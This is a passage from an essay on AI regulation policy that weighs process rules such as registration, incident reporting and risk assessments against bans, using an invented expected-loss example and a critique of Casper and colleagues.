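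The two camps are closer than the dispute suggests. The 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Both sides can accept that a ban needs stronger evidence than a reporting duty, as the argument from inductive risk implies. If a duty is light enough, a regulator should apply it to every model without testing first. In the invented example, if the loss from a needless restriction falls from 5 to 0.5, restricting every model has an expected loss of 0.45, compared with 0.78 for screening with test A first.

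This calculation makes process rules look better than they are, however, because it assumes that the duty prevents the harm, and registering a model doesn't stop an attack. The case for registration depends on the value of what the regulator learns. Casper and colleagues also underestimate the costs when they call the downside of process rules practically negligible. That is fair for registration, their example, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which could involve agent tests or uplift trials that cost far more than paperwork. A regulator still has to ask whether each assessment is proportionate.

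Process rules could eventually replace some of the invented numbers in the decision example with real data. If companies must report incidents and keep their test results, a regulator can check how models involved in incidents scored before release. For harms common enough to count, a few years of reports might show roughly how many harmful models a benchmark misses.
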